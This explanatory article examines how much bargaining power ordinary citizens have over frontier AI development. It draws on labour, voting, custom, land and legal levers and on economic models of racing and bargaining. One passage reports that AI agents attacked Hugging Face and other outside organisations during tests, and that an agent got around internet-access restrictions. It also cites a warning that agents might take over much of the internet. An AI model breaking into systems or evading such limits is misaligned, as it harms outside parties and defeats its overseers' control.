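# Bargaining power of ordinary citizens over AI development

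## What is being bargained over, and who decides

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side loses something if the two fail to agree. Ordinary citizens, meaning people who neither own nor run artificial intelligence (AI) companies, have bargaining power over AI development to the extent that they can use this ability to influence how fast those companies build more capable AI and what precautions they take. Economists, political scientists and historians of labour have long studied how people without formal authority win concessions from those who have it, but applying this work to AI is recent, and much of the evidence comes from the United States.

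Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Development means training and testing models; deployment means releasing and using them, including at work. Most citizens encounter deployed models every day without ever seeing their development, yet some of the gravest hazards depend on choices that developers make before release. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that increasingly capable AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if companies develop or deploy it irresponsibly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

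### An everyday bargain

Suppose a tenant pays £1,200 a month and her lease is up for renewal. If she leaves, the flat will stand empty for two months before the landlord finds someone else at the same rent, so he would collect £12,000 over the year instead of £14,400. He is better off keeping her at any rent above £1,000 a month. She could take a similar flat at £1,150, but moving would cost her £600, so leaving would cost her £1,200 a month over the year. They could therefore agree on any rent between £1,000 and £1,200.

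A party's outside option is what it gets if bargaining fails, and the better that option is, the more the party can demand. For example, a tenant who pays £1,200 in rent might ask her landlord to lower it. If he has a waiting list, he loses nothing when she leaves, so the rent stays at £1,200. If she finds another flat at £1,050, she need not pay more than £1,100 to stay.

However strongly the tenant feels about her rent, her complaint puts no pressure on the landlord unless he believes that she will leave. Public consultation has the same weakness, because the people who respond usually have nothing to withhold if officials ignore them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concluded in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening".

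### Who decides

Executives, major investors and senior officials decide how fast frontier AI is developed and under what safety conditions. Many of them gain from faster development and may give later harms less weight than the public would. Suppliers of chips and computing are also decision-makers, because a developer cannot train a model without either.

It is hard to tell who holds authority inside the companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under rules that keep control away from the buyers. An independent trust appoints four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The trust can remove the directors it appoints but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's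 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. It is also unclear who would make the final decision on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for leaving such a question to the board.

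At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. The foundation also owns 26% of the equity, but Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share would preserve its control even if it sold that stake. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, however, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

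Both companies are public benefit corporations, which legally requires their directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This duty to the public does not itself give the public power over the companies. Experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

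Formal authority can also give way under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, so the episode is weak evidence about how a dispute over safety would end. It is better evidence about leverage, since the company needed something from both its staff and its investors, while the general public took no part.

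Investors generally have less say than their money might suggest. Anthropic has insulated itself from investor pressure, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported, and small shareholders have the least influence. Suppliers are in a stronger position. Anthropic depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced chips and on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and its main cloud suppliers also sell AI models that compete with Claude.

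National governments can permit, restrict or buy AI systems. In late June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let its tools be used in certain offensive operations. Citizens who want more caution therefore cannot assume that a government with power over a developer will use it to demand caution.

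### What decision-makers need from the public

Of these people, only elected officials have to win a public vote. The others still need things the public supplies, including labour. Developers need specialised staff, and businesses that buy AI need employees who will work with it, though automation may reduce the number of employees those businesses need.

Developers also need customers. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much its customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so the company warned investors that growing more slowly than expected could strain its finances. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If enough customers left at once, the loss would quickly hurt a developer in that position.

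Data is a less obvious contribution. Models learn from text, images and records that millions of people produced. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argued that producers of information are in a weak position when they bargain alone. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They proposed that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users delegate their rights to organisations that would negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses. Their position paper leaves open whether developers would agree to such terms.

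Land and electricity are harder to copy. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reported Anthropic's warning that public controversy over data centres could create regulatory hurdles for its power supply. A month earlier, Oracle had invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a party's control, after regulatory setbacks and opposition from environmental groups made it harder to find power for a New Mexico campus that is to serve OpenAI. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reported that Anthropic also told investors it was expanding its data centres abroad to depend less on the United States. This expansion improves the company's outside option, in the terms of the lease example.

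Officials need votes, and by August 2026 candidates of both main US parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements opposing data centres, according to a CNN count cited in Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Companies need legal permission from those officials, so the public can influence companies indirectly. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, whom the state's voters elect, set conditions for not objecting. The resulting memorandum gave the foundation's safety committee its explicit authority to halt releases. Bracy, as her title indicates, credits campaigners with getting California involved. If she is right, public pressure helped to secure a safety condition on release, although the committee's authority will have little effect until someone uses it.

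Local governments can also lose the power to grant or refuse permission. Fortune (2026) reported that officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium on data centres after a state senator urged the state's attorney general to prevent it. A 2025 West Virginia law reduced local governments' zoning powers over data centres. Developers have sued a Michigan township and a North Carolina county to overturn local decisions.

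### Five objects of bargaining

Discussions of giving the public a say in AI often conflate several aims. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "AI democratisation" used for four: wider use of AI, participation in its development, sharing of its profits, and influence over its governance, meaning decisions about how AI should be used, developed and shared. The first three concern access, while governance concerns who decides, and a public with real decision-making power might restrict access to a dangerous model.

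Governance itself needs dividing, because different people decide different parts of it. Citizens and decision-makers can bargain over:

1. The pace of training: how soon a developer trains a more capable model, and with how much computing.
2. Safety conditions on training and release: what tests a model must pass, who checks the results, and what finding would stop the work.
3. Use at work: which tasks an employer gives to AI, and what notice, monitoring rules or protection against dismissal the staff receive.
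4. The siting of data centres: whether one goes up in a given place, and on what terms for water, power and noise.
5. The division of gains: how profits and savings from AI reach workers, taxpayers, the producers of data and everyone else.

Success on one of these need not bring success on another. Seger and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposed voluntary pledge under which a company would give away a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output, currently more than a trillion dollars a year. The pledge could redistribute a vast sum without changing the pace of training. Similarly, a union may win strong rules on how an office uses AI without affecting the laboratory that trained the model.

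Bargaining over where data centres are built comes closer to bargaining over the pace of AI development, since training needs data centres. One commentator in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* noted that opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude but can object to new construction at a city council meeting. But in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Baron Fung, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, expected developers to shift demand to another site if a project was cancelled or delayed, though moving would take some extra time and money. A town's refusal slows frontier training only if the developer cannot soon find computing capacity elsewhere and then cuts training rather than service to customers.

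### The levers

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists labour, consumer demand, voting, collective action and protest among the sources of people's power. It contrasts these with the capital, employment and infrastructure that enterprises control, which give enterprises power over people in turn. For example, a town that refuses a data centre may give up tax revenue and jobs. The paper classifies these kinds of power but does not measure who prevails.

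The table adds data, land and legal permission to the citizens' side. A lever reaches an object directly when the party that bears the loss also decides the matter. This test is easy to meet and doesn't measure how large the loss would be.

| What citizens can withhold | From whom | What it can reach directly | The other side's way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour in ordinary workplaces | Employers that deploy AI | Use at work; division of gains | Other workers, or automation |
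| Labour at frontier developers | Executives and boards | Pace of training; safety conditions; division of gains | Recruits from elsewhere |
| Custom | Frontier developers | Pace of training; safety conditions; division of gains | Other customers, at home or abroad |
| Data | Frontier developers | Pace of training; safety conditions; division of gains | Copies already in hand; other sources |
| Land and electricity | Builders of data centres | Siting; division of gains with the locality | Another town, state or country |
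| Votes | Elected officials | Any of the five within the powers of the office | Voters who care more about other issues |
| Legal permission, through officials and courts | Developers, builders and employers | Any of the five for which the law requires permission | Lawsuits, a higher government's override, relocation |

Each row is a claim that evidence could overturn. The claim in the row on custom, for example, would be wrong about slowing training if boycotts stayed too small to matter, or if a developer responded by cutting prices but kept the same research plans. An effect on the pace of training is especially hard to establish, because someone has to show that a developer trained a model later, or with less computing, than it otherwise would have.

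No single kind of evidence can settle such claims. Theory can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. Polls record what people say they want, but are much less reliable guides to what they would give up to get it. Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents different information or arguments, show what changes people's answers, but those people may not go on to vote differently or strike. Statistical studies of many past decisions can show whose preferences policy tends to follow. However, rich and poor often want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell influence from coincidence, and there have so far been few AI policy decisions to study. Official records such as election returns, statutes and building permits establish what voters and officials did, but not why, nor whether a data centre that one county refused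 was built in the next. Case reports can trace step by step how a threat led to a concession, but reporters tend to choose dramatic cases, and a handful of those cannot show how often a given form of pressure works.

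## Theory: why decision-makers may accept more risk than the public would

Citizens would have little to bargain for if decision-makers chose the same pace and precautions as the public would. Decision-makers might choose differently for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

Decision-makers may be more impatient than the public. Discounting means giving a future gain or loss less weight than the same one today, and an executive who expects to leave in five years may discount a loss in ten years more heavily than a young parent would. Decision-makers may also escape most of the harm. Much of the damage from a dangerous model would be an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A developer that would prefer to wait may still go ahead if it expects its competitors to. Finally, decision-makers who share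 the public's values may choose differently because they sincerely believe that the risk is small or that delay is harmful.

### Changing one cause at a time

Suppose a company can release a model now or delay it to make it safer. Releasing it now gains society 1 unit but adds a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units in ten years, so the expected loss is 10 units. If society discounts at 2% a year, that loss is equivalent to 8.2 units today, so society should wait.

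The decision-maker receives 0.2 of the gain and would bear only 10 of the 1,000 units lost. His expected loss is 0.1, or 0.025 if he discounts at 15% a year, so he goes ahead.

| Who decides | Discount rate | Gain | Expected loss in today's terms | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 2% | 1 | 8.2 | Wait |
| The decision-maker | 15% | 0.2 | 0.025 | Go ahead |
| The decision-maker, if as patient as society | 2% | 0.2 | 0.082 | Go ahead |
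| The decision-maker, if he bore every gain and loss | 15% | 1 | 2.5 | Wait |

In this example, the externality is the main cause of the result. The decision-maker would go ahead even if he did not discount at all, since 0.2 is more than 0.1. If he bore every gain and loss, he would need to discount at about 26% a year or more to go ahead.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, would therefore do more than a longer time horizon to make the decision-maker wait. At a discount rate of 15%, he would wait once he had to bear more than about 81 of the 1,000 units. At 2%, the threshold would fall to about 24, so patience reduces the liability needed but does not eliminate the need for it.

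These numbers are illustrative, and other numbers can give a different answer. If the loss came in fifty years instead of ten, a decision-maker who bore every gain and loss would wait at a discount rate of 2% but go ahead at 15%, so impatience alone would be enough to make them accept the risk. Liability also has limits, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own.

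Competition also changes the example, because if a rival will release an equally dangerous model whatever this company does, waiting gives up the gain without reducing the risk. Beliefs about the risk can matter just as much. A decision-maker who was as patient as society and bore every loss would still go ahead if he estimated the chance of disaster at 0.1%, because he would compare a gain of 1 with an expected loss of 0.82.

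### Models of racing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, safety makes disaster less likely but slows the team down. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

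For example, take two teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. They know each other's capability, and each thinks losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster. If the stronger team takes every precaution, it scores −0.4, and the weaker team can win with any safety level below 0.9. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.1. It then scores 0.5, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions. The stronger team wins, with a 90% chance of disaster.

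Competition alone can lead to a reckless choice here, since neither team is impatient and both would suffer the disaster. *Racing to the precipice* also found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other.

That last result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, but real companies can watch their rivals and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. More advanced technology earns a firm more profit, but developing it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, each firm keeps going regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each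 wants to stop only if the other stops too.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice, which limits how far they go. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Both also race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops. More transparency does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may be tempted to let the rival stop first.

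Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives who described a similar problem at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. While no such agreement is on offer, an executive can express support for a pause without having to act on it.

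A second model by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and when the risk is high enough they hold back out of self-interest. In this model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms are more patient, meaning they have a lower discount rate. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

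The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted even some of society's losses. Those losses are an externality, which gives the public a reason to want both liability and disclosure of what companies are developing internally.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that competitors may race however large the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe would harm the loser of the race as badly as the winner, its size gives neither a reason to come second. The models therefore disagree about whether one competitor's restraint reduces the danger or only lets someone else take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that racing serves a competitor's interests, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. (AGI, or artificial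 general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) These arguments concern rational strategy and cannot establish which kind of race the companies are in.

### Growth against risk

Even without a race, a society would have to decide how quickly to proceed. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but could be misused, with society learning about the danger over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and then speeding up.

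If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress makes slower adoption optimal, because society has more to lose by committing before the dangers are clear. Firms that do not bear all the damage will not adopt at the best rate on their own. Quartz reported the economists' tentative conclusion that a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors, could work best. Their model is about adoption, so it supports slower deployment more directly than slower training.

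Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for economic growth. In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society should continue as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is 10. Society should therefore start using the AI, and stop once people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

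How long society should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to wellbeing. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility, society should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If wellbeing instead has a ceiling, society should stop much sooner. In one standard case it stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative risk has reached 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side falls to 5, and society should not start at all under either assumption. Jones says he made up the risk figures, so they show how sensitive the decision is rather than what it should be.

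Patience doesn't matter in this simple model because the benefits and the losses both continue indefinitely, so the discount rate cancels out. There is also no externality, because everyone shares the growth and the danger. Two people could still disagree completely about whether to proceed because one thinks the yearly risk is 1% and the other thinks it is 2%. Surveys can measure whether decision-makers and the public give different answers, but a gap would not by itself be enough to show selfishness or impatience.

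The model also implies that wealthy executives should be more cautious than the public. A rich person already has most of what money can buy, so he gains less from extra consumption than a poor person and has less reason to gamble on growth. If executives are less cautious, something other than their wealth must explain it, such as profits the public does not share, rivalry or different beliefs.

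### The cost of delay to people alive today

Jones found one important exception to the cautious results. If AI would reduce mortality, people would gain extra years of life as well as consumption, and extra years do not lose their value as people get richer. Even a large risk of extinction can then be worth accepting. Someone who urges speed may therefore be thinking of patients who will die before a cure arrives.

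About 60 million people die each year in a world of about 8 billion. If advanced AI would halve that number, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths, the same expected number as a 0.4% chance of killing everyone alive. Someone who counts only present lives would therefore favor a year's delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but not if it reduced it by a tenth of a point. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for delay. So does counting years of life instead of lives, because many of the people saved from disease would be old.

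The reply fails if the extra time would achieve nothing, and it is weaker if safer AI would bring the cures almost as soon. It also cannot justify leaving the decision to companies, because people who are ill or have ill relatives are members of the public too and could weigh the same considerations.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence of which causes matter in practice. In 2023 the company promised to hold back any model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. By May 2025 it had already loosened this policy by removing a promise to define its next level of safety standards in advance, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*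 reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Making a company's caution depend on the size of its lead suggests competition, since impatience alone would give the company no reason to do so. But a company that simply wanted more revenue might also use its rivals as an excuse.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI stopped more of its work in September after another agent got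 around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

These pauses show that developers will stop some training when they fear losing control of their own systems. They are much weaker evidence that developers would stop because of distant or widely shared risks. The danger was immediate, so even a very impatient executive had reason to act, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and embarrassed customers.

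Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for the whole industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Discounting matters little over such a short period, since even a 15% annual rate reduces the weight of a loss a year away by only 13%.

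His explanation relied more on competition and a change of belief. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was also aware of what delay costs, as his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, so he proposed three steps:

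1. Companies give independent evaluators inside the company the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Altman said he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Governments were less receptive. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported that President Trump opposed slowing down because he wanted to keep the American lead over China.

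Anthropic did delay training its next model without waiting for an agreement. Amodei announced on 30 November that training had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said this was substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work. On the day he announced the delay, Amodei (2026) also proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits on using AI to improve AI, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

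According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and set a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. But it had released its latest frontier models earlier in November. Even the six-week delay would be hard to explain if competition left no room for restraint. However, six weeks may be about as long as a leading company can delay, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what it would have done with a smaller lead.

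The company's lobbying record is less flattering. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei argued that states should remain free to pass stronger rules and opposed weakening liability. Bullock concluded that Anthropic wanted to race with as little democratic oversight as possible. This is one critic's inference, but a company would have good reason to support binding rules if it expected them to restrain its rivals too.

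### Whether public pressure played a part

The timing is consistent with public influence. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced development. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, noted that AI companies were under pressure to answer safety concerns. It also noted that Amodei's November essay appeared as Anthropic prepared for Democrats to take control of Congress in January. The company therefore had a political reason to propose rules before legislators wrote their own.

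Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look careful, because it had just sold shares to the public. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had dismissed the September essay as marketing for the sale. Marketing does not easily explain the delay, since Amodei described the company's delays as costly. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day he announced the latest delay, but their first week of trading had been volatile, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of it.

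Amodei gives the clearest account of outside pressure on the companies, and it is mostly about pressure from people they want to hire. In his November essay he said that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He claimed that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has an interest in believing this because it supports his case for running a leading AI company.

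Amodei denied that a security incident, or a credible fear of one, caused the six-week delay, and said that Anthropic was trying to meet a higher standard. No public evidence shows that voters, customers or protesters made the company choose that standard. They may have influenced it indirectly, through the prospect of legislation or the worries of staff, but the company's statements alone are not enough to establish whether they did.

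## Theory: where citizens' bargaining power comes from and whether AI erodes it

When the public and decision-makers want different things, the outcome depends partly on how well each side could do without the other. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed a rule for predicting the terms two parties would agree on. In its symmetric form, which assumes equal skill and patience, each side gets its outside option (what it would have without an agreement) plus half of the extra value the agreement creates.

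### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the owners of AI companies and the citizens of a country can together produce 100 units of value a year. Without an agreement, owners could secure 20 and citizens 10, so agreement adds 70. Nash's rule chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If citizens get *c*, they gain *c* − 10 and owners gain 80 − *c*. The product (*c* − 10)(80 − *c*) is largest halfway between 10 and 80, so citizens get 45. Owners get the other 55, and each side gains 35 from the agreement.

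Now suppose automation lets owners secure 80 alone. Agreement then adds only 10, so citizens get 15, although they want and need as much as before. If a law then forbids owners from running their systems without public consent, and courts enforce it, owners can again secure only 20 alone and citizens again get 45.

| Situation | Owners alone | Citizens alone | Citizens get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
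| Owners need workers | 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Automation | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Automation, with an enforceable public veto | 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Automation, with a veto that owners have a 50% chance of evading | 50 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Automation, when going ahead alone also endangers citizens | 80 | −10 | 5 | 95 |

Legal power can thus replace labour power, as long as owners expect the government to enforce it. If owners have an even chance of evading a veto, perhaps by moving abroad, the veto restores only half of what citizens lost.

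The last row adds an externality. If the owners go ahead alone, they expose citizens to a danger that citizens count as a loss of 20 units. Citizens then have more to lose if talks break down, so they get only 5 units. Fear of reckless development therefore weakens the public's bargaining position unless the public can stop that development.

The units need not be money, so citizens could take part of their 45 as slower training or stricter tests.

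Under another bargaining rule, the two sides split everything equally unless one side's outside option is worth more than half. Citizens would then get 50 before automation, 20 after it and 50 with the veto. Under both rules, citizens get 30 units less after automation. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared the two rules in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), and their subjects' behaviour fitted the second rule better.

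### Promises, numbers and investment

Citizens may be powerful only briefly. Suppose a crowd could overthrow a country's rulers this year but will have gone home by next year. The rulers can promise to spend more on the poor, but they face a commitment problem: people will not believe the promise because the rulers will have no reason to keep it once the crowd has gone.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that rulers in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because poorer citizens could not rely on the rulers' promises about future taxes. The vote gave those citizens power over the taxes.

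For example, suppose a successful revolt would be worth 30 units a year to citizens, but they can threaten to revolt in only one year out of ten. Even if the rulers handed over all 100 units available that year, citizens would average only 10 a year, so they would still prefer to revolt unless offered something lasting. If they could threaten a revolt every year, the rulers could pay them 30 each time and keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson gave a similar explanation of why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became fully democratic.

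Aidt and Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe, which supports the theory. But Lizzeri and Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many British reformers wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public goods such as sanitation instead of favours. If they are right, people without power can sometimes gain it because part of the elite benefits too.

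Voluntary safety policies, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped, have the same weakness as the rulers' promise. A law is more binding, though a later legislature can repeal it.

Citizens also have to act together. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests their members share, because each member benefits from success whether or not they helped. Suppose a safety rule is worth $20 to each of 10 million people and would cost each of five companies $30 million. The rule would bring the public $200 million in benefits and cost the companies $150 million. Suppose also that a campaign for or against the rule costs $5 million. No citizen has much reason to give even $20, because it would barely change the campaign's chances. Any one of the companies would pay for the opposing campaign by itself, because it stands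 to lose $30 million.

Olson's argument implies that the neighbours of a noisy data centre will organise more readily than the much larger public at risk from a dangerous model. However, it predicts less participation than actually occurs. Millions of people vote although one vote almost never decides an election, and many give money to causes whose success does not depend on their donation.

Even an organised majority may find its government reluctant to act. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a privileged position because officials need jobs and growth, which depend on private companies' decisions to invest. A minister may drop a regulation because she expects it to drive investment away, even if no lobbyist contacts her. AI investment is now large enough for this to matter. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cited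 a White House report that AI investment had raised US GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. In the bargaining example, if a breakdown in talks drove away investment worth 10 units to citizens, their outside option would fall to zero and their share from 45 to 40.

Business can still lose political fights. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) described how American companies lost many fights over pollution and consumer protection in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Vogel thought the public had demanded more of business because the economy seemed strong. If he is right, an AI boom could lead voters to demand more of AI companies even as it makes officials more dependent on AI investment.

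### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

These theories mostly assume that people in power need the population for something. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could end much of this need. Their argument has four steps:

1. States and companies invest in people because people generate taxes and profits, and because voters or rebels can remove leaders.
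2. AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply would generate the taxes and profits instead.
3. Schools, salaries and welfare would no longer bring states and companies an economic return, so they would cut them.
4. People without wages would have little left to withhold and could not force a change of course.

A continuing preference for human workers would not be enough to prevent this. Parents may still want a human teacher, for example, but the state would have less reason to fund the school.

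Drago and Laine compare this future with rentier states, which rely largely on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Some economists believe that such states suffer from a "resource curse", because rulers who can raise money from the resource have little reason to educate their people or listen to them. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a rise in the corporate tax share towards the oil states' levels, with the money coming from AI companies, as a sign that a similar curse was developing.

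They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, so its owners have a long-term reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to run the government and the army, whereas AI and robots might do both.

Technology has shifted power between rulers and populations before. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small class of warriors could have bronze weapons. Iron later made it possible to arm much larger armies, and power became less concentrated.

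*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider process in which even the powerful could lose control. It distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions cannot function without them. AI could weaken both, even if no one intended it and each AI system did what its owner asked.

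Citizens' bargaining power could begin to erode as companies adopt AI to keep up with their rivals. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so if wages fell, businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. The companies that grew richest could then lobby for rules that favoured more automation. Governments, afraid of falling behind other countries, would automate too.

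Citizens would lose influence over the state in several ways:

- Tax: a government that lives on AI profits has less reason to keep its people productive or content.
- Security: soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons under a government's control might not.
- Law: if AI systems draft and interpret complicated rules, people may be unable to understand or challenge them.

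Elections could continue throughout, and public services might even improve.

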